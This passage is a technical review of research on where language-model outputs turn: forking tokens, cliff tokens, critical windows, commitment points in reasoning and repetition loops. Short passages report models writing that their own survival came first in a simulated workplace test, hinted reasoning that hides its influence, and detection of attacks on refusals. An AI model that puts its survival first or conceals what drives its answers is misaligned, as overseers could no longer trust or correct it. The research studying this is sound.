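Johnson and Huo try to calculate where a generation will turn, but researchers can also look for the turning point by experiment. They cut off a finished output after token $t$, have the model write many new continuations from there, and record how each one ends. They repeat this for every $t$. The shares of continuations that reach each ending form the outcome distribution at $t$. If this distribution changes suddenly, the outcome was at least partly decided at that point, even if the text reads smoothly.

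For example, suppose a model writes a story in which somebody flips a fair coin. Up to the words "it landed on", half of the continuations have the coin come up heads. Once the model writes "heads", all of them do. A jump in the outcome distribution is a normal result of making a choice and doesn't have to mean that something went wrong.

Probability theory limits where such jumps can occur. Let $p$ be the chance of a good ending before a token and $p_w$ the chance after the model writes token $w$. The first number is the average of the second over all the tokens the model might write, $p=\sum_w P(w)\,p_w$. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token it actually wrote, the chance of a good ending can fall at that token by at most

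$$p-p_w\ \le\ \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{q}$$

If the chance of success falls from 90% to 10% at one token, the model gave that token a probability of at most 11%. A token that the model was 99% certain to write can lower the chance by only about one percentage point. A large drop at a single token therefore requires that the model had a substantial probability of writing something else that was more likely to lead to success. These limits apply when the continuations use the same sampling settings as the original text.

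### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues introduced the term "forking token" for a token where a likely alternative would have led to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks using greedy decoding. At each token, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each.

They analyzed the results in two ways. The first looks for sharp changes along the answer that the model actually wrote. The second, a survival analysis, asks how likely the model would have been to leave that answer if it had sampled its tokens. The hazard at a token, $h_t$, is the total probability of the alternatives that would greatly change the outcome distribution. With two possible answers, "greatly" means a shift of about 42 percentage points. The chance of getting through the whole text without such a change is then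 $\prod_t(1-h_t)$. (The paper prints a slightly different formula, which would rise with length instead of falling and is presumably a misprint.)

| Task | Answers with a sharp change | Average survival to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Math word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Math word problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
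| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories with two permitted endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin task shows why the two columns differ. None of the greedy answers changed direction partway through, but a sampled answer would have had about an 80% chance of including a token that changed its likely outcome. Low survival therefore means that the model could easily have answered differently, not that its answer shifted. The test for sharp changes can also miss a swing between two answers that are equally far from the start, because it measures only how far the distribution has moved from its starting point.

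Some forking tokens are obvious choices, such as the actress's first name in the earlier trivia question. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation whose solution was 8.9. When stating the result, it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, wrote 9.8, and got the question wrong. Other forks are stranger, such as one in a math problem where the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

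*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) suggests how a punctuation mark can matter this much. In one example, a small Llama model wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and the rest of the sentence left out the person whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, then counted everyone. The comma was harmless in itself, but the wording that followed it left no place for the missing fact. The paper presents its three such cases as illustrations, which do not show how common this is.

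### Telling forks from sampling noise

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of an outcome's probability. If the true probability is 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so estimates at neighboring tokens will often differ by 10 points even when the true probability hasn't changed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent jumpiness comes from this sampling noise. They resampled two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations at each position and up to 1,000 for two of the questions.

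With this much data, most of the jumpiness disappeared. The outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, separated by a few sharp changes, sometimes at a single token. The error shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the remaining variation was noise. Not every question had a large fork. The analysis found jumps of more than 15 points between neighboring positions in 35 questions, and of more than 20 points in 21 of them. The texts were short, at most 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other.

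Noise also affects the largest search for tokens that trigger failures. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 continuations from every token of 1,610 solutions to math problems by seven small open models. They defined a cliff as a token at which the estimated chance of a correct answer fell by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error (in practice, at least 18 points). In one example, a Llama model factoring 1,092 wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3. Its chance of success collapsed, and its final answer was wrong.

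Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs. To check that these matter, they took wrong solutions and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% from after it. Because the samples were new, a lucky or unlucky first estimate can't explain this difference.

But many individual cliffs are probably false. Ko and colleagues classify between 9% and 48% of each model's cliffs as "deterministic", meaning that the model was more than 99% certain to write the token. Under the rule above, such a token can lower the chance of success by only about one point, so a true fall of 18 points is impossible. Noise across many comparisons probably explains these cliffs. When the true chance of success stays near 50%, noise alone should produce a "cliff" at about one token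 in 300, and a solution can contain hundreds of tokens.

Deterministic cliffs make up about 207 of the 709. If noise affects near-certain and uncertain tokens equally often, roughly 290 cliffs in total are false. Such noise would also explain why training the models to avoid deterministic cliffs helped least, and it casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that larger models fail more deterministically. This objection does not apply to the biggest cliffs. Eighty cliffs remained under a stricter threshold of at least 50 points, so at most one solution in 20 contained a fall that large.

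### The theory of critical windows

Li and colleagues offer a theory of why forking tokens occur. They treat a model's possible responses to a prompt as a mixture of groups, such as right and wrong solutions, and ask how much of a text we can delete and regenerate before the result stops belonging to the same group. For example, if we regenerate only the last sentence of a story about a cat, the new ending will still be about a cat, but if we regenerate everything from the first mention of the cat onward, the new story may be about a dog.

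The theorem makes this precise. Let $A$ be a group of outputs, and let $B$ be a larger group that contains it. Let $A_n$ and $B_n$ be the distributions of their first $n$ tokens, and $R_n$ the same for all outputs outside $B$. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose that

$$\mathrm{TV}(A_n,B_n)\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{TV}(B_n,R_n)\ge 1-\epsilon^2$$

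The first $n$ tokens barely distinguish $A$ from the rest of $B$, but they clearly distinguish $B$ from everything else. If we keep the first $n$ tokens of an output from $A$ and regenerate the rest, the results will look like typical members of $B$, to within a distance of $\epsilon\,(1+\max(1,W)/\sqrt2)$. Here $W$ is the total probability of outputs outside $B$ divided by that of outputs inside it. A critical window is the stretch of text over which regeneration goes from producing outputs typical of $B$ to producing only outputs in $A$.

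An agent might code to the end in 90% of its sessions and switch to looking at photographs in the other 10%. If the two groups of sessions read exactly alike for the first 500 tokens, a photograph session regenerated from any point in that stretch has a 10% chance of ending in photographs again. After token 500, the text starts to differ between the groups. By Bayes' rule, each token then multiplies the odds of a photograph ending by how much more likely that token is in a photograph session than in a coding session. The odds must grow 81-fold for the probability to rise from 10% to 90%. This takes two tokens if each is ten times as likely in a photograph session, 47 if each is 1.1 times as likely, and 442 if each is 1.01 times as likely.

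The theory therefore allows slow decisions as well as fast ones. In Li and colleagues' own model of problem solving, a solver takes steps toward the right answer 60% of the time in a strong mode and 40% of the time in a weak mode. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.01, the window closes within about 500 steps, however long the solution is. That is a small part of a 100,000-step solution but all of a 400-step one.

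The theorem also applies only if some $n$ satisfies both conditions, and Li and colleagues note that there may be none. Any finished text belongs to one group or another, so the transition has to happen somewhere. The theory is general enough to describe that transition in image generators as well as language models. It doesn't explain why a model has a bad group of outputs or predict how often the model will enter one.

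### Critical windows in real models

Li and colleagues first tested the theory on a task where they already knew which tokens decided the outcome. They had Llama-3.1-8B complete five sentences, choosing between two words in each, such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". The chance of regenerating the same choices jumped exactly at the first letters of each chosen word.

They then took 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks and had three models solve them with written reasoning. They cut each solution at a series of points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of getting the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between one cut and the next. On competition mathematics, windows appeared in 42% of the solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, 30% of those by Phi-3 and 17% of those by Qwen-2.5. Each cut removes a fraction of the text,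 so a jump between two cuts may be spread over many tokens.

Solutions with a window were less accurate, by between 3 percentage points (Qwen on one set of math problems) and 73 points (Llama on easy science questions). Li and colleagues connect this gap to mistakes that the models make inside the windows. But the gap would exist even if windows caused no mistakes, because hard questions produce both more windows and more errors. A window can appear only if the model might have given a different answer. When a model always gets a question right, regenerating from any point gives the same answer, so no window appears. A fairer comparison would use several solutions to the same question.

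For harmful output, the theory treats safe and harmful responses as two groups that separate within the first few tokens, because refusals tend to open in recognizable ways. A detector based on this idea flagged five types of attack 5 to 10 times as often as harmless prompts. When a model reasons before answering, the outcome may be decided later in the text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) resampled ten completions after each sentence of the reasoning. It used prompts whose outcome varied from one reasoning trace to another but was almost always the same for any one finished trace. This selection ensures that the outcome is decided somewhere in the reasoning, but that could happen within one sentence or gradually over many.

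### Decisions in longer reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers usually resample them by sentence. To find which sentences change the final answer, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 continuations per sentence for 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences each. The model often replaces a deleted sentence with a paraphrase, which doesn't test whether the idea matters, so they compared the original only with continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning.

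By this measure, sentences that set a plan or reconsider an earlier step matter more than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, makes calculations look most important. Bogdan and colleagues argue that forced answers are misleading here because an early plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable, even though the model can't give the right answer until it has done the calculation.

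*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of sudden decisions by using forced answers on three newer models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. For gpt-oss-20b, confidence was usually near either its starting level or its final one, and the largest rise at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss after 43% to 68%.

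After the boundary, the model often still expressed doubt and rechecked the result, but this later text had little effect on its answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, gpt-oss kept its answer 95% of the time. When they gave it only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers there, it kept its answer 61% of the time. They had excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 points. This guaranteed a large rise somewhere in every case, but they also found that the rise was concentrated in one sentence. Bogdan and colleagues' objection implies that the model may have been heading for its answer well before it could state it.

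Some influences build up slowly within a single text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model exam questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They picked 40 pieces of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved longer and longer portions of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually with each added sentence, without any single sentence deciding the outcome. The hint had shaped many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

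Macar and colleagues also found that a sentence that looks decisive can have little effect. In a simulated workplace test of harmful behavior, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Resampling removed these statements easily, and removing them barely changed what the models did. Planning sentences were harder to remove because the same ideas kept reappearing later, but removing them completely had more effect.

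### When a mistake becomes final

A fall in the chance of success becomes a lasting failure only if the model can't recover. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* includes this condition in its definition of error. It measures drift as the distance between the text so far and a correct text, and it treats passages with the same meaning as identical, so a paraphrase adds no drift. Drift begins when the model has written something whose meaning prevents it from still reaching a correct text.

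Once a text has drifted by $r_t$, only $\eta-r_t$ of the error tolerance $\eta$ remains, so a token that would have been harmless earlier can now end the run. Small commitments thus raise the hazard rate before anything has visibly failed. The paper argues that they do more damage in poetry, where distant parts depend on each other, than in code, where most dependencies are local. Its proof does not establish this difference. It shows that quality must decay exponentially when dependencies are dense, but for local dependencies it shows only that the decay is no worse than exponential, which the paper's definitions guarantee for every kind of text.

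Reasoning models sometimes undo drift, although the theory also assumes that later tokens never do. Of the solutions in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff, 32% still ended correctly. Some of these had false cliffs, so there was nothing to recover from, but others recovered from a very low chance of success. In one competition problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another, though neither token was where it made its arithmetic error. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct the error, and its chance of success rose to 80%.

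*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that it is easier to push a model into a hallucination than out of one. The experiment copied internal activations between a correct and an invented answer to the same prompt. Copying from the invented answer spoiled the correct one in 87.5% of cases, while copying from the correct answer repaired the invented one in only 33.3%. Control copies had an effect in 10% to 13% of cases. The paper also finds that the two answers diverge at the first generated token and calls this immediate commitment. This is weaker evidence, because two different answers to one prompt must diverge somewhere, and the first token that differs may not be the one that decides whether the answer is true.

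The most direct study of lasting failure is Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They resampled wrong solutions to hard math problems by two Qwen3 models, in steps of at least 400 tokens. A solution has a point of no return at the first step after which the estimated chance of success is at most 10% and never rises above that again. By this rule they sorted wrong solutions into three kinds:

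- In a capability gap, the chance is already that low before the model writes anything.
- In a near miss, it stays above 10% throughout, and the model gets the answer wrong anyway.
- In the remaining cases, the model loses a real chance of success partway through.

Capability gaps were the most common kind of failure for both models. Fewer than half of the wrong solutions had a real chance of success at the start, so most of them contain no shift to find. Solutions with a point of no return came second, but these had typically been unlikely to succeed for a while before they reached it. The best chance still available just before that point was usually low, and only some solutions kept a chance above 25% until then.

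These points also came late in the text. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds more than 85% of failure onsets in the first 30% of the reasoning, but it marks an onset wherever a valid passage is followed by an invalid one. The two results are compatible if models make errors early and lose the ability to correct them much later. Noise may also make these points appear later than they are, since one success among eight continuations is enough to count a step as recoverable. If the true chance of success is 2%, this happens 15% of the time, and it can happen again at every later step. Subhnil and colleagues used 16 continuations at some steps, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

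### What resampling costs

The number of tokens generated in resampling grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions to resample from and more text to generate after each one. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for every GPT-3.5 answer in 2024. The 2026 follow-up used 1.77 billion tokens in all, and Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per solution. Generating 64 continuations to the end of a 10,000-token text from every position would take 3.2 billion tokens.

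Resampling at fewer positions takes less computation but can miss forks. *Forking Fast* combines information from neighboring positions and cuts computation about fourfold without locating forks less accurately. However, testing only every 16th token more than doubled the error near forks compared with testing every fourth token, and the forks were effectively lost.

A live monitor would have further problems. These experiments judge continuations against a known answer or a fixed list of outcomes, but users usually don't know the answer in advance. Monitoring agents is even harder, because each continuation from the middle of a run needs its own copy of the files, websites and other tools as they were at that moment. Resampling is therefore mainly useful for studying finished texts and for providing labels that researchers can use to test signals inside the model that take less compute to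 measure.

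## Laboratory studies of repetition loops

Repetition loops are easier to study than hidden turning points because a short program can detect repeated text. Researchers can therefore count loops in thousands of outputs and train small models to loop from causes the researchers control.

Repetition loops were a problem before chatbots. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to them in 2020 with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which showed that models of GPT-2's generation write bland, repetitive text when the decoding method strongly favors probable words. In 2022, *Learning to Break the Loop*, by Xu and colleagues, examined how each repetition makes the next one more probable. Loops later became less severe as models grew and their training data improved.

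Repetition loops returned with reasoning models, whose written reasoning (chain of thought) contains many steps that revisit earlier work, such as restating the problem, checking a result or starting again. A model that learns to take such steps when they are useful can also take them unnecessarily.

### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, every model looped on some problems.

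| Model | Share of answers that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Loosening the strict criterion to ten repeats of a 10-token sequence raises QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the solution needed many times. The strict criterion doesn't require the repeats to be consecutive or to last until the end of the output, so it measures how common loops are, but not when they start or whether they persist.

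The most informative comparison in the table is between QwQ-32B and the two OpenThinker3 models, which learned by imitating its reasoning. A perfect imitator would loop as often as its teacher, but the smaller student loops in 30% of its answers and the teacher in only 4%, so most of the student's loops must come from something it learned wrongly. The smaller student also looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest, which supports the same conclusion.

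The Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which learning errors produce loops. In the first, the training texts continue from a point in a proof with the correct next step with probability $1-p$, and restate something already known with probability $p$. Restating is easy to learn, but the correct step depends on the problem, and the model can't identify it among $n$ candidates.

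Let $q_0$ be the probability that the model gives to restating, and $q_i$ the probability it gives to candidate $i$. If the $n$ kinds of problem are equally common, training minimizes the average loss

$$\ell=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

with all the probabilities summing to one. The minimum is at

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, restating keeps its probability of 0.30, while the remaining 0.70 splits evenly among the five indistinguishable ways of making progress, at 0.14 each. Restating is therefore the most probable single action, even though the training texts make progress more than twice as often as they restate. Greedy decoding selects restating, returns to the same decision and selects it again. Three indistinguishable candidates are enough to cause this, since each would get only 0.23.

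To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on walks through small star-shaped graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a root, where five paths branch off, and one of them ends at the goal. At each node, the training walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only choice of path is at the root, and transformers trained this way are known to have trouble learning which one to take.

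The trained model behaved much as the formula predicts. Under greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. On graphs with shorter paths, where the model did learn the right branch, the loops disappeared.

The formula also shows how temperature helps. At temperature $T$, the chance of jumping back from the root is

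$$\frac{0.3^{1/T}}{0.3^{1/T}+5\times 0.14^{1/T}}$$

which is 30% at temperature 1, 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. A model that followed it exactly would jump back about nine times at temperature 0.2 before it picked a path, and the trained transformer averaged about six.

This explanation doesn't require the model to change during the run. In the basic experiment, the probability of jumping back didn't grow as the loop went on. The text stops progressing and starts repeating when the model reaches a decision it would have handled badly at any time, though the shift can look like a sudden breakdown.

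### The same mistake again

In some loops, the model does real work but ends in the same error each time. To study these loops, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walk so that it took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. No branch is hard to learn, because the correct probability for each is 0.2.

The trained model came close to 0.2 but was slightly off in the same direction each time. On consecutive visits to the root, its highest-probability path stayed the same 80% of the time. If its errors had been independent from visit to visit, greedy decoding would have tried paths roughly at random and found the goal after about five attempts. Instead, the model visited its most-used path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

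At least part of the bias was present before it affected the model's output. The model's second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and copying an earlier choice can't explain this because greedy decoding never takes that path.

The two problems can combine. In another experiment, the training walk took the correct one of ten paths half the time and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. Suppose the model can't identify the correct path, but its earlier output shows which wrong path it has already tried. Its best estimate of that path's probability is 0.125, and the other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding picks the most probable path, so it repeats the wrong one. In the experiment, the most-used path received almost 17 visits on average.

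### How repetition strengthens itself

A learning error explains why a model repeats a step, but in real loops the next token also becomes more predictable. Pipis and colleagues plotted the probability of the most likely next token in two long loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B and found that it rose toward 1 after the final loop began.

They reproduced this in the star graphs by making one in every thousand training examples a walk that only moved back and forth between the start and the root. Bayes' rule explains why so few examples were enough. An ordinary walk moves from the start to the root with probability 0.7 and jumps back with probability 0.3, while a back-and-forth walk always does both. Each full cycle therefore multiplies the odds that the text is a back-and-forth walk by about 4.8.

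An ideal learner's probability of jumping back would be 30% on the first visit to the root and 32% on the third, then 39%, 60%, 84% and 96% on the next four. Steadily accumulating evidence thus produces a fairly abrupt switch, much as in the theory of critical windows. The trained model's probability also rose toward 1 in most runs. At temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps back went from 6 to 34.

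Large models may plausibly learn the same thing from ordinary training data, since some pages in it repeat the same text many times. However, the experiment shows only that a small number of such examples would be enough.

### LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke loops with LoopBench, a collection of 700 problems, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and four are puzzles that require careful bookkeeping, such as working out who is lying in a circle of people.

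They distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a digit or block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, the model repeats one or more whole sentences. These are the average rates for each type of model, with the open models at temperature 0.6 and the commercial ones at their default settings:

| Type of model | Models | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
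| Open, reasoning | 12 | 20% | 17% |
| Open, instruction-tuned | 5 | 21% | 0.8% |
| Open, base | 3 | 18% | 1.3% |
| Commercial, reasoning on | 6 | 11% | 1.5% |
| Commercial, reasoning off | 6 | 12% | 0.4% |

Numerical loops are about equally common in all types of open model, but statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. This fits the idea that training on chains of thought supplies the steps that make up a loop. However, rates vary widely within a type. Among open reasoning models, the rate of statement loops ranges from 4% for Qwen3-32B to 45% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

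Numerical loops are a doubtful measure of failure, because many correct decimal expansions repeat. One of the published problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could count as a loop. The criterion doesn't distinguish this answer from a clear failure, such as a model writing digits far beyond the requested length.

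Some of the puzzles have no solution. One asks for the shortest path across a four-dimensional grid, from the point where all coordinates are 0 to the point where all are 9. Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the path can't pass through any point in between whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum starts at 0, ends at 36 and changes by 1 at each move, so every path has to pass through a forbidden point where the sum is 3.

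In another, twelve people make statements about who is lying, and the question is who tells the truth. Qwen3-32B found two consistent solutions, then reasoned that such puzzles normally have only one, so it must have made a mistake. It kept returning to this argument until it was repeating itself word for word. The puzzle does have exactly two solutions, but the model got stuck because it didn't accept that answer.

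Duan and colleagues conclude that statement loops begin at an impasse, where the model can neither find a solution nor stop. Their examples support this, but they also mean that LoopBench partly measures how models handle impossible requests. On AIME problems from 2025, the same open reasoning models looped in 0% to 10% of their answers at temperature 0.6. These rates are also lower than those Pipis and colleagues reported, because Duan and colleagues used a higher temperature and penalized tokens the model had already used.

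### What happens at the onset

Duan and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token, in individual outputs from two models as the outputs began to loop. Entropy fluctuated widely during normal reasoning, then fell sharply toward zero at the first verbatim repetition and stayed there.

The model's hidden states also became nearly identical from one cycle of the loop to the next. The researchers compared the vectors for the same token, such as a sentence-opening "But", in successive cycles. The vectors grew more alike with each cycle, until their cosine similarity was almost 1 and the distance between them was almost zero.

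Duan and colleagues found that sentences began to repeat in meaning before they repeated in wording. They averaged the hidden states within each sentence and sorted the sentences of a text into 200 clusters. In several examples, the text began cycling through the same few clusters while the wording still varied, as in "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." They also built a loop predictor that uses this early stage.

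How sudden a loop looks therefore depends on how its onset is defined. A loop defined by repeated wording begins at a single token, while one defined by repeated meaning begins earlier and takes many sentences to settle. The hidden states are still converging after the words have become identical. The fall in entropy results partly from aligning the plots on the first exact repetition, since text that the model is copying is easy to predict. The plots show individual runs, which are needed to judge abruptness, but the researchers did not test whether a break fits these series better than a steep curve.

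Duan and colleagues explain the loops through attention patterns. Both models attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, which gives a V-shaped pattern when attention is plotted by position. Once repeated sentences fill the recent text, the model attends mostly to repetition, which makes further repetition likely. They also found that words like "Wait" and "But" became more frequent just before statement loops and received more attention.

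These attention patterns are weaker evidence about causes than the star-graph experiments. The V-shaped pattern also appears in healthy text, so it can't explain on its own why a loop begins. A model will also tend to give "Wait" more total attention when the word appears more often, whether or not that attention does any harm. Showing that attention causes the loop would require changing only the attention weights.

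### How the two explanations fit together

Learning errors mainly explain how a model enters a loop, and self-reinforcing attention explains why it stays there. Pipis and colleagues' star-graph experiments involve both, because the rare looping examples made an existing loop harder to leave without noticeably changing how the model started out.

The best evidence for combining them comes from an experiment in which Pipis and colleagues let the teacher take over the student's text. They used two AIME problems on which OpenThinker3-1.5B looped:

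- In one problem, twelve letters form six alphabetized pairs. The student kept restating that the letters in a pair are in alphabetical order. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made good progress without looping, while the student looped in all five of its own new attempts.
- In the other, the task is to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The student looped once, got out, and later became stuck listing the same sums, such as 7 + 6 + 4 = 17. When QwQ-32B took over at that point, it got stuck in the same loop in all five attempts.

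In the letter problem, both models continued the same text and only the student looped, so the student's own errors mattered. In the other problem, the teacher, which rarely loops by itself, got stuck in a loop when continuing text it hadn't written, so the text mattered too. The teacher still did better than the student on that problem, making progress in 34 of 50 attempts at temperature 0.7, compared with 10 for the student. The experiment covers only two problems, and greedy attempts from the same text are nearly identical, so it illustrates the two influences but doesn't measure how large they usually are.

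Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship with size and conclude that capacity is not the problem. The Duan team's figures are less clear-cut than that conclusion. Among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into the older Qwen series, the total loop rate on LoopBench falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. Among the Qwen3 models, it stays near 30% at every size. A newer 8-billion-parameter distilled model loops in only 15% of its answers. Larger models seem to loop less when they are trained the same way, but the training method can matter more than size.

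### Getting out of a loop

Models sometimes escape an established loop, although Duan and colleagues call such loops "nearly inescapable". In the problem about divisibility by 22, the student derived a contradiction, then repeated the whole faulty derivation about five more times. It escaped when it miscalculated a sum it had previously gotten right, which happened to give it a different set of cases to work through. In new attempts starting from the first contradiction, it repeated the derivation two or three more times and then noticed the original error.

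These loops repeated the same meaning in varied wording. The verbatim loops at the end of both problems lasted until the token limit. Self-reinforcement would lead us to expect this, since varied wording makes the next token less certain and gives the model more chances to leave the loop.

Outside intervention often breaks even verbatim loops. Duan and colleagues inserted a short instruction to conclude and give the answer after three repeats of a statement loop or twenty of a numerical one. With greedy decoding and up to 4,000 further tokens, the models then finished their reasoning in 58% to 82% of statement loops and 58% to 80% of numerical loops. Finishing didn't require a correct answer, but the result shows that the loop depends on the exact text in the model's context and that one new sentence can break it.

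Whether a loop forms can also depend on chance. Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, sampled ten answers from each of 13 instruction-tuned models to each of about 11,000 ordinary prompts. They flagged 956 combinations of prompt and model, about 0.7%, in which at least one answer ran to an extreme length. In some cases, only part of the set of ten degenerated, although the prompt and settings were the same. Because the flags are based on length, they may include answers that rambled without repeating.

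### Temperature as a remedy

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature, partly to prevent loops. LoopBench shows how much this helps. For the 12 open reasoning models, the average rates at three settings were:

| Temperature | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 3% |

Higher temperature removes most statement loops but far fewer numerical ones. The higher settings also let the models sample from more candidate tokens, so the reduction may not be due to temperature alone. For the two Phi-4 models, numerical loops were about twice as common at the highest setting as at the lowest.

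Raising the temperature helps a model escape loops but doesn't correct the learning errors that cause them. In a version of the star-graph task where the training walks also explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal 72% of the time and needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The extra steps came from the same misplaced probabilities that cause loops at low temperature. Where the learning errors were small, as in the task with five equally likely paths, raising the temperature worked very well, and the model's answers were as short as a perfect learner's.

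Changing the training data addressed the cause more directly. When Pipis and colleagues slightly biased the training walks toward untried paths, the greedy model stopped revisiting paths and always reached the goal. Nobody knows yet how well this carries over to real chains of thought, where an untried path is much harder to define.

### A transition in temperature, not in time

Physicists have found that the change from repetitive to random text has the mathematical form of a phase transition, like the one in which a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated thousands of texts at each of many temperatures, mainly with a Pythia model of 160 million parameters. They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly the words at one position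 predict those at another. Their main quantity adds up these correlations over a text of $N$ words:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,t'}C(t,t')$$

Here $C(t,t')$ is the correlation between finding a proper noun at position $t$ and finding one at position $t'$. As texts get longer, $\tau$ levels off if distant words are unrelated, but grows in proportion to $N$ if the text has a pattern that never fades.

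Below a temperature of about 1, $\tau$ kept growing, and the texts repeated lines such as "The number of schools in the United States". Above that temperature, $\tau$ leveled off and the texts became incomprehensible. Close to 1, correlations faded slowly, as they do in human writing. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and small models in five other languages showed the same change.

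This is a sharp change between sets of texts that Nakaishi and colleagues generated at different temperatures. The temperature is constant within each text, so no text crosses the transition as it grows longer. Like the cliff in task size that Song and Cai found, the change is compatible with either a sudden or a gradual onset in an individual run.

The researchers conjecture that, away from the critical temperature, text stays natural only up to a certain length, and that this limit increases as the temperature approaches the critical value. Some modern models rarely repeat themselves even well below the critical temperature, perhaps because their limit is longer than most answers. If someone could measure this limit, they could predict roughly how long a model can write before loops become likely.

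### Models released in 2026

Newer models can still loop, at least on strange inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested ten open models on prompts of 40 tokens that a random procedure had picked from a small model's vocabulary. They scored repetition by the fraction $D_n$ of an answer's $n$-token sequences that are distinct:

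$$r=1-D_2D_3D_4$$

An answer counted as degenerate if $r$ was at least 0.99. If the three fractions are equal, at most about a fifth of the short sequences in such an answer are distinct.

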